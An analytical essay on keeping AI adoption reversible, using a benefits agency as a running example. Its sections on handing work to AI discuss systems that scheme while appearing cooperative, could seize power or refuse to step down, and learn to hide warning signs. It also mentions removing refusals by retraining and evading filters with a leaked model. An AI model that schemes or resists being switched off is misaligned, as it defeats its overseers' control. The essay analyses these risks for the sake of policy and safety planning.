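The publisher can still delete the model's files from its own website and ask other sites to do the same. It can sue companies that break the licence, warn users about a fault and offer a corrected version. Most businesses will probably cooperate, but one surviving copy is enough to supply everybody again. If 10,000 people have downloaded the model, and each has a 99.9% chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that no copy survives is about 1 in 22,000.

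In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model stayed in circulation. A publisher also can't rely on the safeguards it trained into a model, because anyone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

Withholding a model's weights gains only a short delay if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model. If nobody else is, a developer who publishes the weights makes a permanent decision for everyone, including people who will never use the model. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists the choice between open-weight and closed releases among the early decisions that shape how AI develops later.

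The same permanence can be an advantage for users. Customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost access to both models overnight in June 2026. No supplier could withdraw an open-weight model from an organisation running it on its own computers. If the benefits agency held the weights of its claims system, it could keep the version it had tested for as long as it liked. Years later, it could run old claims through that version to work out whom it had wrongly refused. An agency that rents its model may be unable to do this once the supplier retires the model.

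To run its own copy of the model, the agency would need to own or rent computers and have engineers to maintain it. A copy that never changes also keeps its faults. Holding the weights protects the agency from being forced to stop using the model, but it doesn't help the agency stop by choice if it has only forty assessors to do the work.

### Actions that outlast the agent

An AI agent can take a step that nobody can undo, even if its operator switches it off a second later. Suppose the benefits agency has an agent write to claimants' landlords. If the agent overwrites a file by mistake, staff can restore a backup. If it pays a landlord twice, the agency can ask for the money back. But if it attaches a claimant's psychiatric report and the landlord reads it, the claimant can't get her privacy back, even if the agency pays her compensation and a court orders the landlord to delete the report.

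Whether people can undo an action often depends on what they did beforehand. If an AI agent deletes a database, people can restore most of it from a copy made an hour earlier, as long as the agent could not delete the copy too.

Speed also makes an agent's mistakes harder to contain. An assessor who handled four claims a day and misunderstood the rule about enclosures would send at most four wrong letters daily, while a system that handles 3,600 claims could send 3,600. If the agency took five working days to notice, the mistake could affect 18,000 people, and switching the system off would help only those whose letters hadn't gone out.

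### How people could lose the means to reverse course

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, boycotting and striking, but more importantly because these institutions can't run without people. Firms have to pay workers, who spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

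Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of *rentier states*, which get most of their income from oil or similar sources and tend to answer less to their citizens because they need less tax from them. The example is suggestive, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Oil wealth may therefore do more to stop a state from becoming accountable than to make an accountable state less so.

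According to this argument, AI could remove this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to others. A system that can do almost any mental work might leave few tasks that people do better. Firms and governments that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't. People would also stop training for work they expected to disappear, which would make the switch to AI harder to avoid.

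People would then lose the means to reverse the change, because most of those means depend on people being needed. As a rough measure, if half of all workers went on strike while labour received 60% of output, output would fall by about 30%. If labour's share had dropped to 6%, the same strike would reduce output by about 3%. Officials would also lose their power to refuse. Nine hundred assessors could have stopped the benefits agency from applying an unlawful rule by declining to sign, but forty could not if the system decides nearly all claims without them. A government with AI police and surveillance might break up protests before they grew.

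Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to reinforce one another. If wages disappeared, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would keep people fed, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them. Culture might not correct the problem either. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but one spread by AI systems could survive without healthy human followers.

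*Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* claims that civilisation serves people mostly because they are useful to it, so it will serve them less when human thinking stops being useful.

### Objections and replies

The benefits agency seems to count against this claim, because governments support disabled people who can't work and whose labour they therefore don't need. The claim may still hold if working voters want that support in case they or their relatives fall ill. But then the support depends on the power of people who can work, and nobody knows how long it would last if almost everyone were unable to work.

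*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether institutions serve people as well today as the argument assumes. If institutions already respond poorly to correction, proposals that depend on them responding well need rethinking. The paper also describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo that sets out a sequence much like the agency's, in which people delegate more because they are slower than AI, their abilities weaken, and resistance becomes harder.

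A more direct objection is that people would still own things. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who lives entirely on investments can't replace lost savings by working, as a worker can.

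*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary people could lose most of their power to a small group of owners and officials, but doubts that this group would lose power too unless the AI systems had harmful aims. It guesses that everyone losing power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. This distinction wouldn't matter much to most people, because a claimant who can't get a decision changed gains little if a few hundred other people still could.

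Those few hundred might not let themselves be pushed aside, since they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and would be few enough to make a deal. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, someone who worked on the original paper answered that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve such problems. In an arms race, cleverer diplomats might reach a settlement, or they might find cleverer ways to commit their side to threats. The respondent was uncertain, and thought that much depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

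Defenders of the argument note that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king has no say in how the government spends them. A critic replied that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered those executions. The critic's case seems stronger, since the argument is supposed to explain how power can be lost without a fight.

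Jedlička thinks there would be a fight over AI as well. In his view, gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, such as strikes, political movements and revolts. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide slide less likely. His examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers whose union demanded rules on AI in 2023. The Luddites resisted mechanisation but didn't stop it. The writers had more leverage because studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this kind of leverage.

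Gradual change should also leave time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving most of the work until later, when people will understand the problem better and have powerful AI to help. This makes sense if the damage becomes obvious while people still have leverage, but economic growth could hide it. In a milder version of the scenario, people become richer while their share of economic influence falls, so the usual statistics would look excellent. The objection therefore depends on whether society learns about the damage before lock-in makes it too hard to reverse, which is the same problem the benefits agency faces. Nobody has estimated how fast either the learning or the lock-in would happen for a society.

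### Trusting systems that could take power

Handing a lot of trust to AI systems could end people's control much faster. Once the systems are able to seize power, people can reverse the handoff only if the systems would step down when told to. Nobody could safely test whether they would, because systems with aims of their own might obey every order until one threatened something they needed.

Redwood Research argues that competition may force people to accept this risk, because as AI improves, organisations that insist on making their own decisions will fall behind those that defer to AI. Precautions meant to contain a hostile system will also stop working at some level of capability. One of the main strategies for dealing with AI risk is therefore to have AI systems do nearly all the work of making their successors safe, handling outside threats and choosing strategy. Redwood Research warns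 that rushing this would be extremely risky and would much prefer to have more time.

Competition can make it safer for a developer to hand over to AI systems early. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its systems are untrustworthy, and that another year's work would cut this to 10%. Without rivals, it should wait. But suppose there is also a 15% chance that a rival's AI will cause a catastrophe during that year, and that the developer's systems, if trustworthy, could prevent it if relied on now. Waiting then carries a risk of 15% plus 10% of the remaining 85%, or 23.5%, compared with 20% for handing over at once. The developer should wait only if the danger from rivals is below about 11%. Each developer that hurries for this reason increases the danger to the others, which gives them more reason to hurry.

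If people do defer to AI systems, Redwood Research advises choosing ones only slightly above the minimum ability needed, about as capable as the best human experts. Such systems might still work more than 30 times as fast as people. They would be easier to oversee than more capable systems and less likely to *scheme*, meaning secretly pursue their own aims while appearing to cooperate. They would also find it harder to seize power, so people would have a better chance of recovering from misplaced trust, though Redwood Research doesn't consider such a recovery a promising hope.

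The plan is for these systems to stay willing to accept correction, make each new generation more trustworthy, and leave people in charge of long-term choices about values. Redwood Research estimates that if the first systems are good enough, they would have an over 90% chance of managing the remaining risks, even with a lead of only about a month over rivals. The estimate depends heavily on that condition. The analysis behind it mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming, which it describes as a large part of the difficulty.

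Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project expect powerful actors to trust AI systems too early and hand over decisions to them too late. This could lead to an awkward period in which AI systems run their own data centres and could take over if they tried, while people still insist on making decisions that the systems would make better. People would have accepted most of the danger and gained only some of the benefit. The AI Futures Project isn't confident in this forecast, and it allows that such a period might be sensible, since even an obedient system may have the wrong values. Redwood Research also worries that developers will put off deferring to AI because it sounds frightening, but keep building more capable systems.

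### Handing over in stages

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer has proposed handing over to AI systems in stages. Human researchers would aim only to replace themselves safely with AI systems about as good as they are. Those systems would build and check slightly more capable successors, which would then do the same. Clymer imagined an AI system that faithfully imitates an expert doing three months of work. It creates a system that can do six months of work, which creates one that can do twelve. After nine doublings, a system could do more than a century of work.

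Each system would only have to judge a successor slightly better than itself, but small failures could add up. If each step has a 99% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, all nine steps will succeed about 91% of the time. If the chance is 95% per step, that falls to 63%. Clymer hoped that a varied group of systems would find and fix one another's mistakes, so that errors would shrink instead of accumulating.

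Critics were more worried about the first step. If the earliest system was scheming, developers could train it until the signs disappeared, but this might only teach it to hide them better. One suggestion was to use the signs only to reject a system, then train a new one by a different method. This is probably safer, but developers who try enough methods may eventually pick a scheming system that passes their tests. Clymer agreed that preventing the first systems from faking good behaviour was most of the problem left for humans to solve.

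Working in stages keeps only the early steps reversible, because people can understand and restrain the next system only early on. Clymer accepted that people couldn't control the systems at the end of the chain, which would be fully able to act against their wishes. People would be relying on trust passed down from one system to the next, and they might not know which step was the last one they could have reversed.

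### Constitutions that AI could enforce

Kokotajlo gives another reason governments might trust AI systems. Two rivals that don't believe each other's promises might both trust a system built to enforce a treaty. That system could go on enforcing the treaty long after everyone who signed it had died.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that human-level AI would make it technically possible to lock in an institution's values for millions of years. Human institutions change partly because their members die and the next generation interprets the rules differently. Engineers could store an AI system's values exactly, repair damaged data with error correction, and keep copies in so many places that no local disaster could destroy them all.

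In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a dominant government might lock in a constitution. It would train an AI system to understand the constitution and want to enforce it. It would then build every police and military AI system to obey the constitution, consult the enforcer about unclear cases, and stop anyone from building disloyal systems. The aims of these systems might shift as they learned from experience, so the government would keep the original enforcer and reload it to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

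As a further safeguard, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having many copies of an AI system vote, each with different experiences. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10% chance of drifting from its original values, the chance that a majority drifts is only about 3 in 10,000. But voting won't help if one persuasive argument would sway every copy. A sufficiently cautious institution could then shield its AI systems from such arguments, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy.

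The plan depends on several things that may never happen. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the intended values, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that people could learn how with enough time and effort. The institution would also need enough economic and military power that no rival could disrupt it. A treaty between equals could work without a dominant power, but each side would need proof that all of the other's police and military AI was loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks future methods for reading a system's aims from its weights could provide that proof.

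Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue only that such institutions are feasible. They allow that almost nobody may choose to create an institution that they couldn't later change. They also consider the possibility that careful moral thinking leads to much the same conclusions wherever it starts. In that case, only institutions that refused to do such thinking could preserve very different values.

Sceptics can point out that no political order has lasted for anything like a million years. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but friction stops the ball, and it isn't clear that anything similar would slow a civilisation. MacAskill suggests three things that might, all of them possible but none yet begun: an end to death, to surprising new technologies and to threats from outside.

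If an AI system had enforced a disability support law from 1950 exactly as its drafters understood it, it might still be denying support to people with illnesses that doctors described later. However, permanent enforcement could also protect people's ability to change their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI could preserve democratic decision-making, among other goals. People could then still change the law, but they couldn't abolish the procedure for changing it.

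### Beliefs that people and AI teach each other

The benefits agency could also get stuck repeating a mistake, even if nobody requires it to. Suppose its supplier retrains the system every year on the decisions that assessors approved, many of which they approved because the system had proposed them. The retrained system may then make the same proposals with higher confidence. If the assessors take this as independent support, they will become more certain that the proposals are right without any new evidence.

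*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) mathematically models a feedback loop between an AI adviser and the people it advises. The adviser and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, each makes a new, imprecise measurement. The adviser also combines everyone's current beliefs with its own evidence and tells everyone the result, which they combine with their own beliefs.

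They give more weight to a belief if its holder is more confident, and then multiply that weight by how much they trust the holder. The AI adviser trusts each person to degree λ₁, and each person trusts the adviser to degree λ₂. A value of 1 means treating somebody else's belief as being as reliable as one's own, and 0 means ignoring it. The people don't talk to each other. They also don't realise that the adviser's answer already contains their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence again. Errors become permanent if

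(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is how much an old belief grows on one trip round the loop. The adviser shrinks each person's belief by λ₁ but adds up *N* − 1 of them, and each person then shrinks the total by λ₂. With 100 people and one adviser, equal trust in both directions gives these results:

| Trust in each direction | Growth on one trip | Weight of an old belief after ten trips |
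|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | About a millionth of the original |
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 times the original |
| 0.10 | 1 | Unchanged |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 times the original |
| 0.20 | 4 | About a million times the original |

Above the threshold, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add to people's knowledge at a steady rate. The earliest errors eventually outweigh everything people learn later, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. At or below the threshold, the group arrives at the truth.

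A threshold of 0.1 seems low, and with millions of users the required trust would be far lower if the adviser gave each person the same weight as before. But an adviser that learns from more people will probably give each of them less weight, and if λ₁ falls in proportion to the number of people, adding more makes no difference. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that readers may be less moved by a poll of five million people than by a conversation with five friends.

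The result also doesn't show by how much the group will miss the truth. In the example, the final belief is largely an average of 100 people's early measurements, so it could be closer to the truth than most of them were at the start. The greater danger is a mistake that most people share from the beginning, or a fact that changes later, because the group becomes too certain to respond to new evidence.

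Qiu and colleagues ran simulations to see whether something similar happens in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, played 100 people and an authority that they thought was an expert but that got its views from them. They discussed four topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people, taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. On every topic, their views converged near one end of the scale. In the example that the paper shows in detail, two opposing camps had merged into one tight cluster after 200 rounds.

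These simulations show that this kind of loop can erase disagreement, but they don't confirm the formula. The formula predicts that a group will settle near an average of its early views, whereas the simulated groups moved to extremes. The model's biases may have caused this, since one model simulated every person. The simulated people also received no new evidence that could have corrected them.

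Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and ChatGPT models over a year. If ChatGPT was both learning from its users and influencing them, the range of ideas in their messages should have narrowed faster after each update. The researchers measured how closely related the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were, and found a downward bend in diversity after all three updates they could study.

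Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of these ideas fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures suggested less diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Another change around the same dates could also have caused the bends, and the researchers say they aren't certain why diversity dropped.

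Even a real drop in diversity wouldn't show that people had come to believe anything false, because a group's views also become less diverse when its members learn the right answer. A company that runs a chatbot could test the loop more directly by randomly choosing which users get a model trained on recent conversations, then checking whether those users' beliefs become harder to correct.

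## Ways to keep decisions reversible, and what they cost

An organisation has to pay for being able to stop using an AI system while the system is working well, when the expense looks most like waste. Some laws now make organisations pay for part of this, but they mostly help customers switch suppliers and do much less to help them return work to people.

### Handing over work in stages

In a staged rollout, an organisation starts by giving a system a small share of the work. It writes down in advance what results it requires before adding more, and what would make it go back. The benefits agency could start with a tenth of its claims, or 360 a day. Each week, assessors would decide a random 100 of these themselves, without seeing the system's answers. If the system had got more than ten wrong, the agency would return to human assessment while it found out why.

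If the system gets 5% of claims wrong, it has about a 1% chance of failing this test in any week, so the agency would have a false alarm roughly once every two years. If it gets 15% wrong, it has a 90% chance of failing in the first week. At two hours a claim, the checks would take five assessors working full time.

The test is much less likely to catch a fault that affects few people. Suppose 4% of claimants have illnesses that come and go, and the system wrongly refuses half of them. Its overall error rate rises only from 5% to 7%, and it fails the test about one week in eleven. The agency would need a separate condition for these claimants, but it can write one only if it already suspects a problem.

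The agency should write these conditions before leaving becomes expensive, because the expense would lead it to write laxer ones later. It also has to keep its old application form and its staff until the last stage is over. Otherwise, going back will cost more than it assumed when it set the conditions. Even with these precautions, whoever wrote the conditions can usually rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

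### Practising without the system

Aviation regulators make pilots practise. In the United States, an airline pilot can serve on a passenger flight only after making three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Pilots also train regularly in simulators, where they fly by hand through emergencies such as stalls. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights, but didn't require it.

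Counting landings probably tests the skill pilots are least likely to lose. They need more practice at working out what has gone wrong. The equivalent practice for an assessor would be to read the medical letters for a new claim and decide it before seeing the system's proposal, and signing proposals would not count towards it.

An exit drill tests whether the whole organisation can work without the AI system. Once a quarter, the agency could switch off the system for one region and have its forty assessors decide that region's claims for a day. The region would have to be small, because the assessors can decide only 160 claims in a day. The drill would show that the application form no longer asks applicants to describe an ordinary day, and that the housing department's computers can't read a written decision. Staff who only read through an exit plan would probably miss both problems.

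### The price of keeping thirty assessors in practice

Suppose the smaller agency from the earlier staffing calculation, which began with 100 assessors, gives its claims to an AI system. It would normally keep only five assessors, to hear appeals, but it is considering keeping 30, who would continue deciding claims by hand.

The 25 extra assessors cost 1.25 million a year if each costs 50,000. Training replacements for the 15% who leave each year adds about 0.2 million. The total of 1.45 million is about 30% of what the agency would otherwise save on assessors' salaries.

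If the agency has to withdraw the system, it will need 100 assessors again. As before, each assessor can teach two recruits a year. Thirty assessors could rebuild the staff in two years if they all taught, while five would need four years. The fallback therefore spares claimants two years of an unsound system. It is worth its cost if the chance of having to withdraw the system in a given year is greater than the yearly cost divided by the harm avoided.

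The agency could also keep the skill more cheaply by giving the 30 assessors other work that it needs done anyway and having them decide claims by hand one day a week. Practice would then cost 0.3 million a year and training 0.2 million.

| Harm from an unsound system each year | Harm avoided by leaving two years sooner | Break-even yearly chance of withdrawal, full-time practice (1.45 million) | Break-even yearly chance, one day a week (0.5 million) |
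|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 10 million | 14.5% | 5% |
| 10 million | 20 million | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| 20 million | 40 million | 3.6% | 1.3% |

These are chances of having to return the work to people. A fault that switching to another supplier's model would fix doesn't count, so the relevant chance may be quite low. The cheaper arrangement also assumes that one day a week is enough practice, and the studies of lost skill don't establish whether it is.

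The practice that keeps assessors ready as a fallback also lets the agency audit its models for the same salaries, a benefit the table leaves out. If thirty assessors each decide four claims one day a week, they produce 120 independent decisions a week. In just over eight weeks, the agency would have the 1,000 or so it needs to compare two models.

### Confirming irreversible steps

Some actions need a check beforehand because no fallback can undo them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists reversibility among the task properties that should determine how an organisation delegates. An email that an agent drafts has no permanent effect until the agent sends it. The framework recommends stricter limits on authority and liability for irreversible tasks such as making a financial trade or deleting a database.

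Users seem to make a similar distinction. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used the AI agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They most wanted the agent to ask before emailing a professor (4.65 on a five-point scale), which was also the task they trusted it with least. They were less concerned about having it check which version of an assignment to hand in, though the stakes were higher, perhaps because they could verify the answer. Some regretted that the agent had acted without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result a success. The study had only one email task, so we can't tell whether the students minded more that the email was irreversible or that a professor would see it.

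People who want to approve actions don't always check them well. In Anthropic's test, people were less likely to refuse a dangerous command after they had handled many other requests. Confirmation therefore works best when requests are rare. The benefits agency would need 75 people to confirm all 3,600 of its daily decisions at ten minutes each, but only one or two to confirm the 2% that involve sending medical records outside the agency.

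A delay can also make an irreversible step reversible for a while. If the agency had held its letters for five working days, staff could have stopped all 18,000 with the mistake about enclosures, but every claimant would have waited an extra week. If staff checked 60 random letters a day, the agency could hold letters for only one day, because the check would have about a 95% chance of catching, on the first day, any mistake that affected one letter in twenty.

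The EU's AI Act requires some of these measures for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that a person can override or reverse an output and stop the system. An organisation that uses one must assign competent people to oversee it, and must suspend its use if the organisation has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights. A supplier that finds its system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

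These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The European Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest date for systems like the agency's, and the Council gave the amended rules its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties won't require the agency to keep enough assessors to decide claims after it suspends the system.

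### Expiry dates and scheduled votes

If the authorisation for an agency's AI system has an expiry date, it lapses unless somebody wins an argument for renewing it, so nobody has to win an argument for removing the system. A vote on renewal also lets a new minister drop the system without admitting a mistake.

Legislators often renew powers that are due to expire. In 2001, the US Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but it made most of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly extended two others, which lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to agree on another renewal. An expiry date can therefore end a power, but it may take a long time.

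A sunset clause doesn't keep a decision reversible if nobody can manage without the AI system. If an agency had only forty assessors, too few to do the work themselves, parliament would renew its authority to use AI just before it expired. The vote has to come early enough for the agency to rebuild its staff before it loses the system.

Suppose the authorisation lasts five years. An agency that needs four years to rebuild would have to decide after one year, but one that needs two years could decide after three. If a fault in an unsound system has a 20% chance of being discovered each year, the agency has a 20% chance of knowing about it after one year and 49% after three. The thirty practised assessors would therefore also make the vote better informed.

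Scheduled reviews take officials' time and make everybody's plans less certain. A supplier may invest less in a system that parliament could end in three years, and recruits may not want to train for a job that depends on the same vote.

### Exit terms agreed before signing

A customer can bargain best before it signs, while the supplier still wants the contract. It can negotiate the notice period, the format in which the supplier will return its data, and how much help it will get in moving to another system. The benefits agency should also ask for continued access to the version of the model that decided its claims, so that it can trace wrongful refusals.

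*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, from the White House budget office (OMB), asks US agencies to consider lock-in when they buy AI. It covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025 onwards, and extensions they agree after that date. Under it, agencies should write licences that avoid lock-in and make sure they can use the parts needed to run and monitor a system for as long as necessary. Contracts should permanently bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. JD Supra also lists recommended clauses on knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and clear pricing.

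The memo exempts AI in national security systems, so it did not cover the classified networks from which the Pentagon had to remove Claude. It also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. The second exemption keeps the paperwork manageable, but agencies are especially likely to lose track of AI built into other products they buy.

### The EU's switching rules

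The European Union's Data Act, whose text is on EUR-Lex, has given customers of cloud services a right to switch since 12 September 2025, so they no longer have to negotiate all of their exit terms. A customer can move to another supplier or to its own computers, or have its data erased. The supplier can demand at most two months' notice. It must then complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. During the move, it must keep the service running and support the customer's exit strategy. Afterwards, it must leave the data available for at least 30 more days.

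According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the right applies whatever the contract says, even if the customer signed it before September 2025. Suppliers can still offer fixed-term contracts and charge customers for leaving early. Goodwin's *Navigating the EU Data Act* (2025) predicts disputes over whether these fees are proportionate, and predicts that enforcers will focus on terms that discourage switching.

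If the Act covered the benefits agency's contract, which costs 20 million a year, the agency would owe about 5 million for two months' notice and a 30-day move, or 15 million if the move took seven months. It would also owe the early termination fee. Depending on that fee, the total could be far below the 60 million it would owe under the earlier five-year contract.

Under EU rules, cloud suppliers can't charge for the switching process itself from 12 January 2027. Until then, they can charge no more than the switch costs them. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that the customer may still have to pay two suppliers during the move, reconnect and test its software, and rebuild any feature the new service lacks. It suggests running an export test before committing to a date, to find which files, permissions and connections need separate attention. A customer that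 permanently runs two clouds side by side, perhaps to keep a second supplier ready, can still be charged for moving data between them.

The Act fits AI systems imperfectly. It covers some cloud software, depending on how the service works. If a supplier has built most of a system's main features for one customer, the ban on switching charges doesn't apply. Suppliers also don't have to hand over trade secrets or intellectual property, which would probably include a model adjusted using the benefits agency's past decisions.

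The rules may change again, because the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 to reduce the cost of complying with the Data Act and other digital laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) sets out the proposed wording. The Council of the EU announced its own position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), but that position is not yet law. In early December, the January date for ending switching charges had not changed.

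### Tested exit plans and second suppliers

Banks and other financial firms in the EU have to plan in more detail how they would leave a supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* sets out. The strategy must allow for the supplier failing or its service getting worse.

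*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) also requires firms to write an exit plan for each such contract, and to review and test it periodically. The plan must be realistic, rest on plausible scenarios, and cover long interruptions, failed service and an unexpected end to the contract. Firms must also keep enough skill in-house to oversee the supplier.

For most organisations that depend on AI, this is probably the best existing model, because a test can expose a plan that would fail in practice. But the regulation doesn't specify what a test involves, so a firm might only talk through the plan in a meeting. A firm could also meet the skills requirement with staff who can oversee a supplier but can't do its work, such as bank employees who can read an audit report but have never assessed a loan.

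Keeping a second supplier ready makes an exit plan more credible, as it did for the Pentagon. The benefits agency could give a rival model a tenth of its claims and increase that share if its main model failed. The agency would lose some of its bulk discount and have to maintain two sets of connections. Each proper comparison of the two models would also take one assessor a little over a year.

### Correcting a model after its release

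A developer can also limit the damage by restricting a faulty model instead of shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of restriction, drawing on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. A developer can combine them to act on a suspected fault without cutting off every user.

| Correction | What the developer does | What it could mean for the benefits agency |
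|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Blocks some users, or admits only approved ones | Nothing, if the agency is on the approved list |
| Limit frequency | Caps the number of requests | At half the usual volume, 1,800 claims a day would wait |
| Restrict capabilities | Filters outputs, or limits how much the model can read at once | The system might be unable to read a long medical file |
| Restrict uses | Bans high-stakes applications, or the use of outside tools | The agency might lose the system while most customers keep it |
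| Shut down | Takes the model off the market, cuts its power or destroys it | Forty assessors would face 3,600 claims a day |

In one of the paper's invented cases, a company raises the number of requests that users can make each hour, which makes its model much more useful for running agents. Journalists then discover that people are using the agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services and energy. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding safeguards.

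In another example, attackers use a rival's leaked model to get past a company's filters, and the company's model starts giving out instructions for making an airborne form of rabies. The company considers keeping access for approved customers but decides that attackers could hack into their accounts, so it removes the model completely. It first helps customers whose work affects people's safety switch to less capable systems or human operators. This works only if those customers still have human operators.

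O'Brien and colleagues worried that developers would become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers came to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to define fallbacks with their customers in advance, to write the right to restrict a model into contracts, and to decide which restrictions should start automatically. They noted that this approach doesn't work for open-weight models.

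AI companies' published frameworks contain parts of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The common elements include limits on access to dangerous capabilities, and conditions for stopping a deployment when a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. They do not include fallbacks for customers or a full set of graded corrections.

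Individual companies have gone further. In its 2025 framework, xAI planned to revoke the accounts of users involved in a catastrophic event and, if necessary, to shut a system down until it had a more targeted response. Companies also use corrections that their frameworks don't describe in detail, as OpenAI did when it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. Chinese rules require assessments before release and reports of incidents, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes the country's preparation for AI emergencies as underdeveloped.

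The benefits agency should ask its supplier which of the five corrections it might use, how much warning it would give, and whether the agency would be on the approved list. A ban on high-stakes uses might be the most likely correction to catch the agency unprepared. The developer would consider the ban milder than a shutdown, but the two would be equally bad for the agency.

### Objections to paying for an exit

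A firm that keeps thirty people in practice at doing the work without AI gives up about 30% of its savings on salaries, and a competitor that keeps none can charge less. Over several years, the first firm might lose its customers. This is a good argument for requiring every firm to bear the cost, as DORA does for financial firms, though such a rule won't protect them from competitors abroad. A benefits agency has no competitors, so the only objection there is the strain on its budget.

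Organisations could also share a fallback. Ten agencies with similar rules could fund one reserve of thirty assessors, each paying a tenth of the cost. But if all ten rented the same AI system, they would probably all need the reserve in the same week.

**Suppliers may not invest if customers can leave easily.** Suppose a supplier spends 15 million adapting its system to the agency and expects to recover this evenly over five years. If the agency could leave after two years without paying a fee, the supplier would lose 9 million. It might refuse the contract or raise its price to cover the risk. A termination fee of 9 million after two years, falling by 3 million a year, would protect the investment and cost the agency much less than paying for three unused years. The Data Act doesn't rule out such fees, and its exemption for custom-built systems partly addresses the same concern.

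A supplier that believes in its product may also sell more of it by making it easy to drop, because a system is worth more to a customer that can easily leave it.

**A second supplier's model may have the same faults.** If two models each get 5% of claims wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on one claim in 400. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong on at least one in 40. Models trained on similar data could easily make the same mistakes about illnesses that come and go. The agency can check for this before it signs by running both models on old claims whose correct outcomes it knows.

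A second supplier is still useful if the main one goes bankrupt, raises its prices or suspends its model. But the agency needs people to handle faults that all the models share, which is a reason to spend some of the money on assessors even if a spare model looks like much better value.

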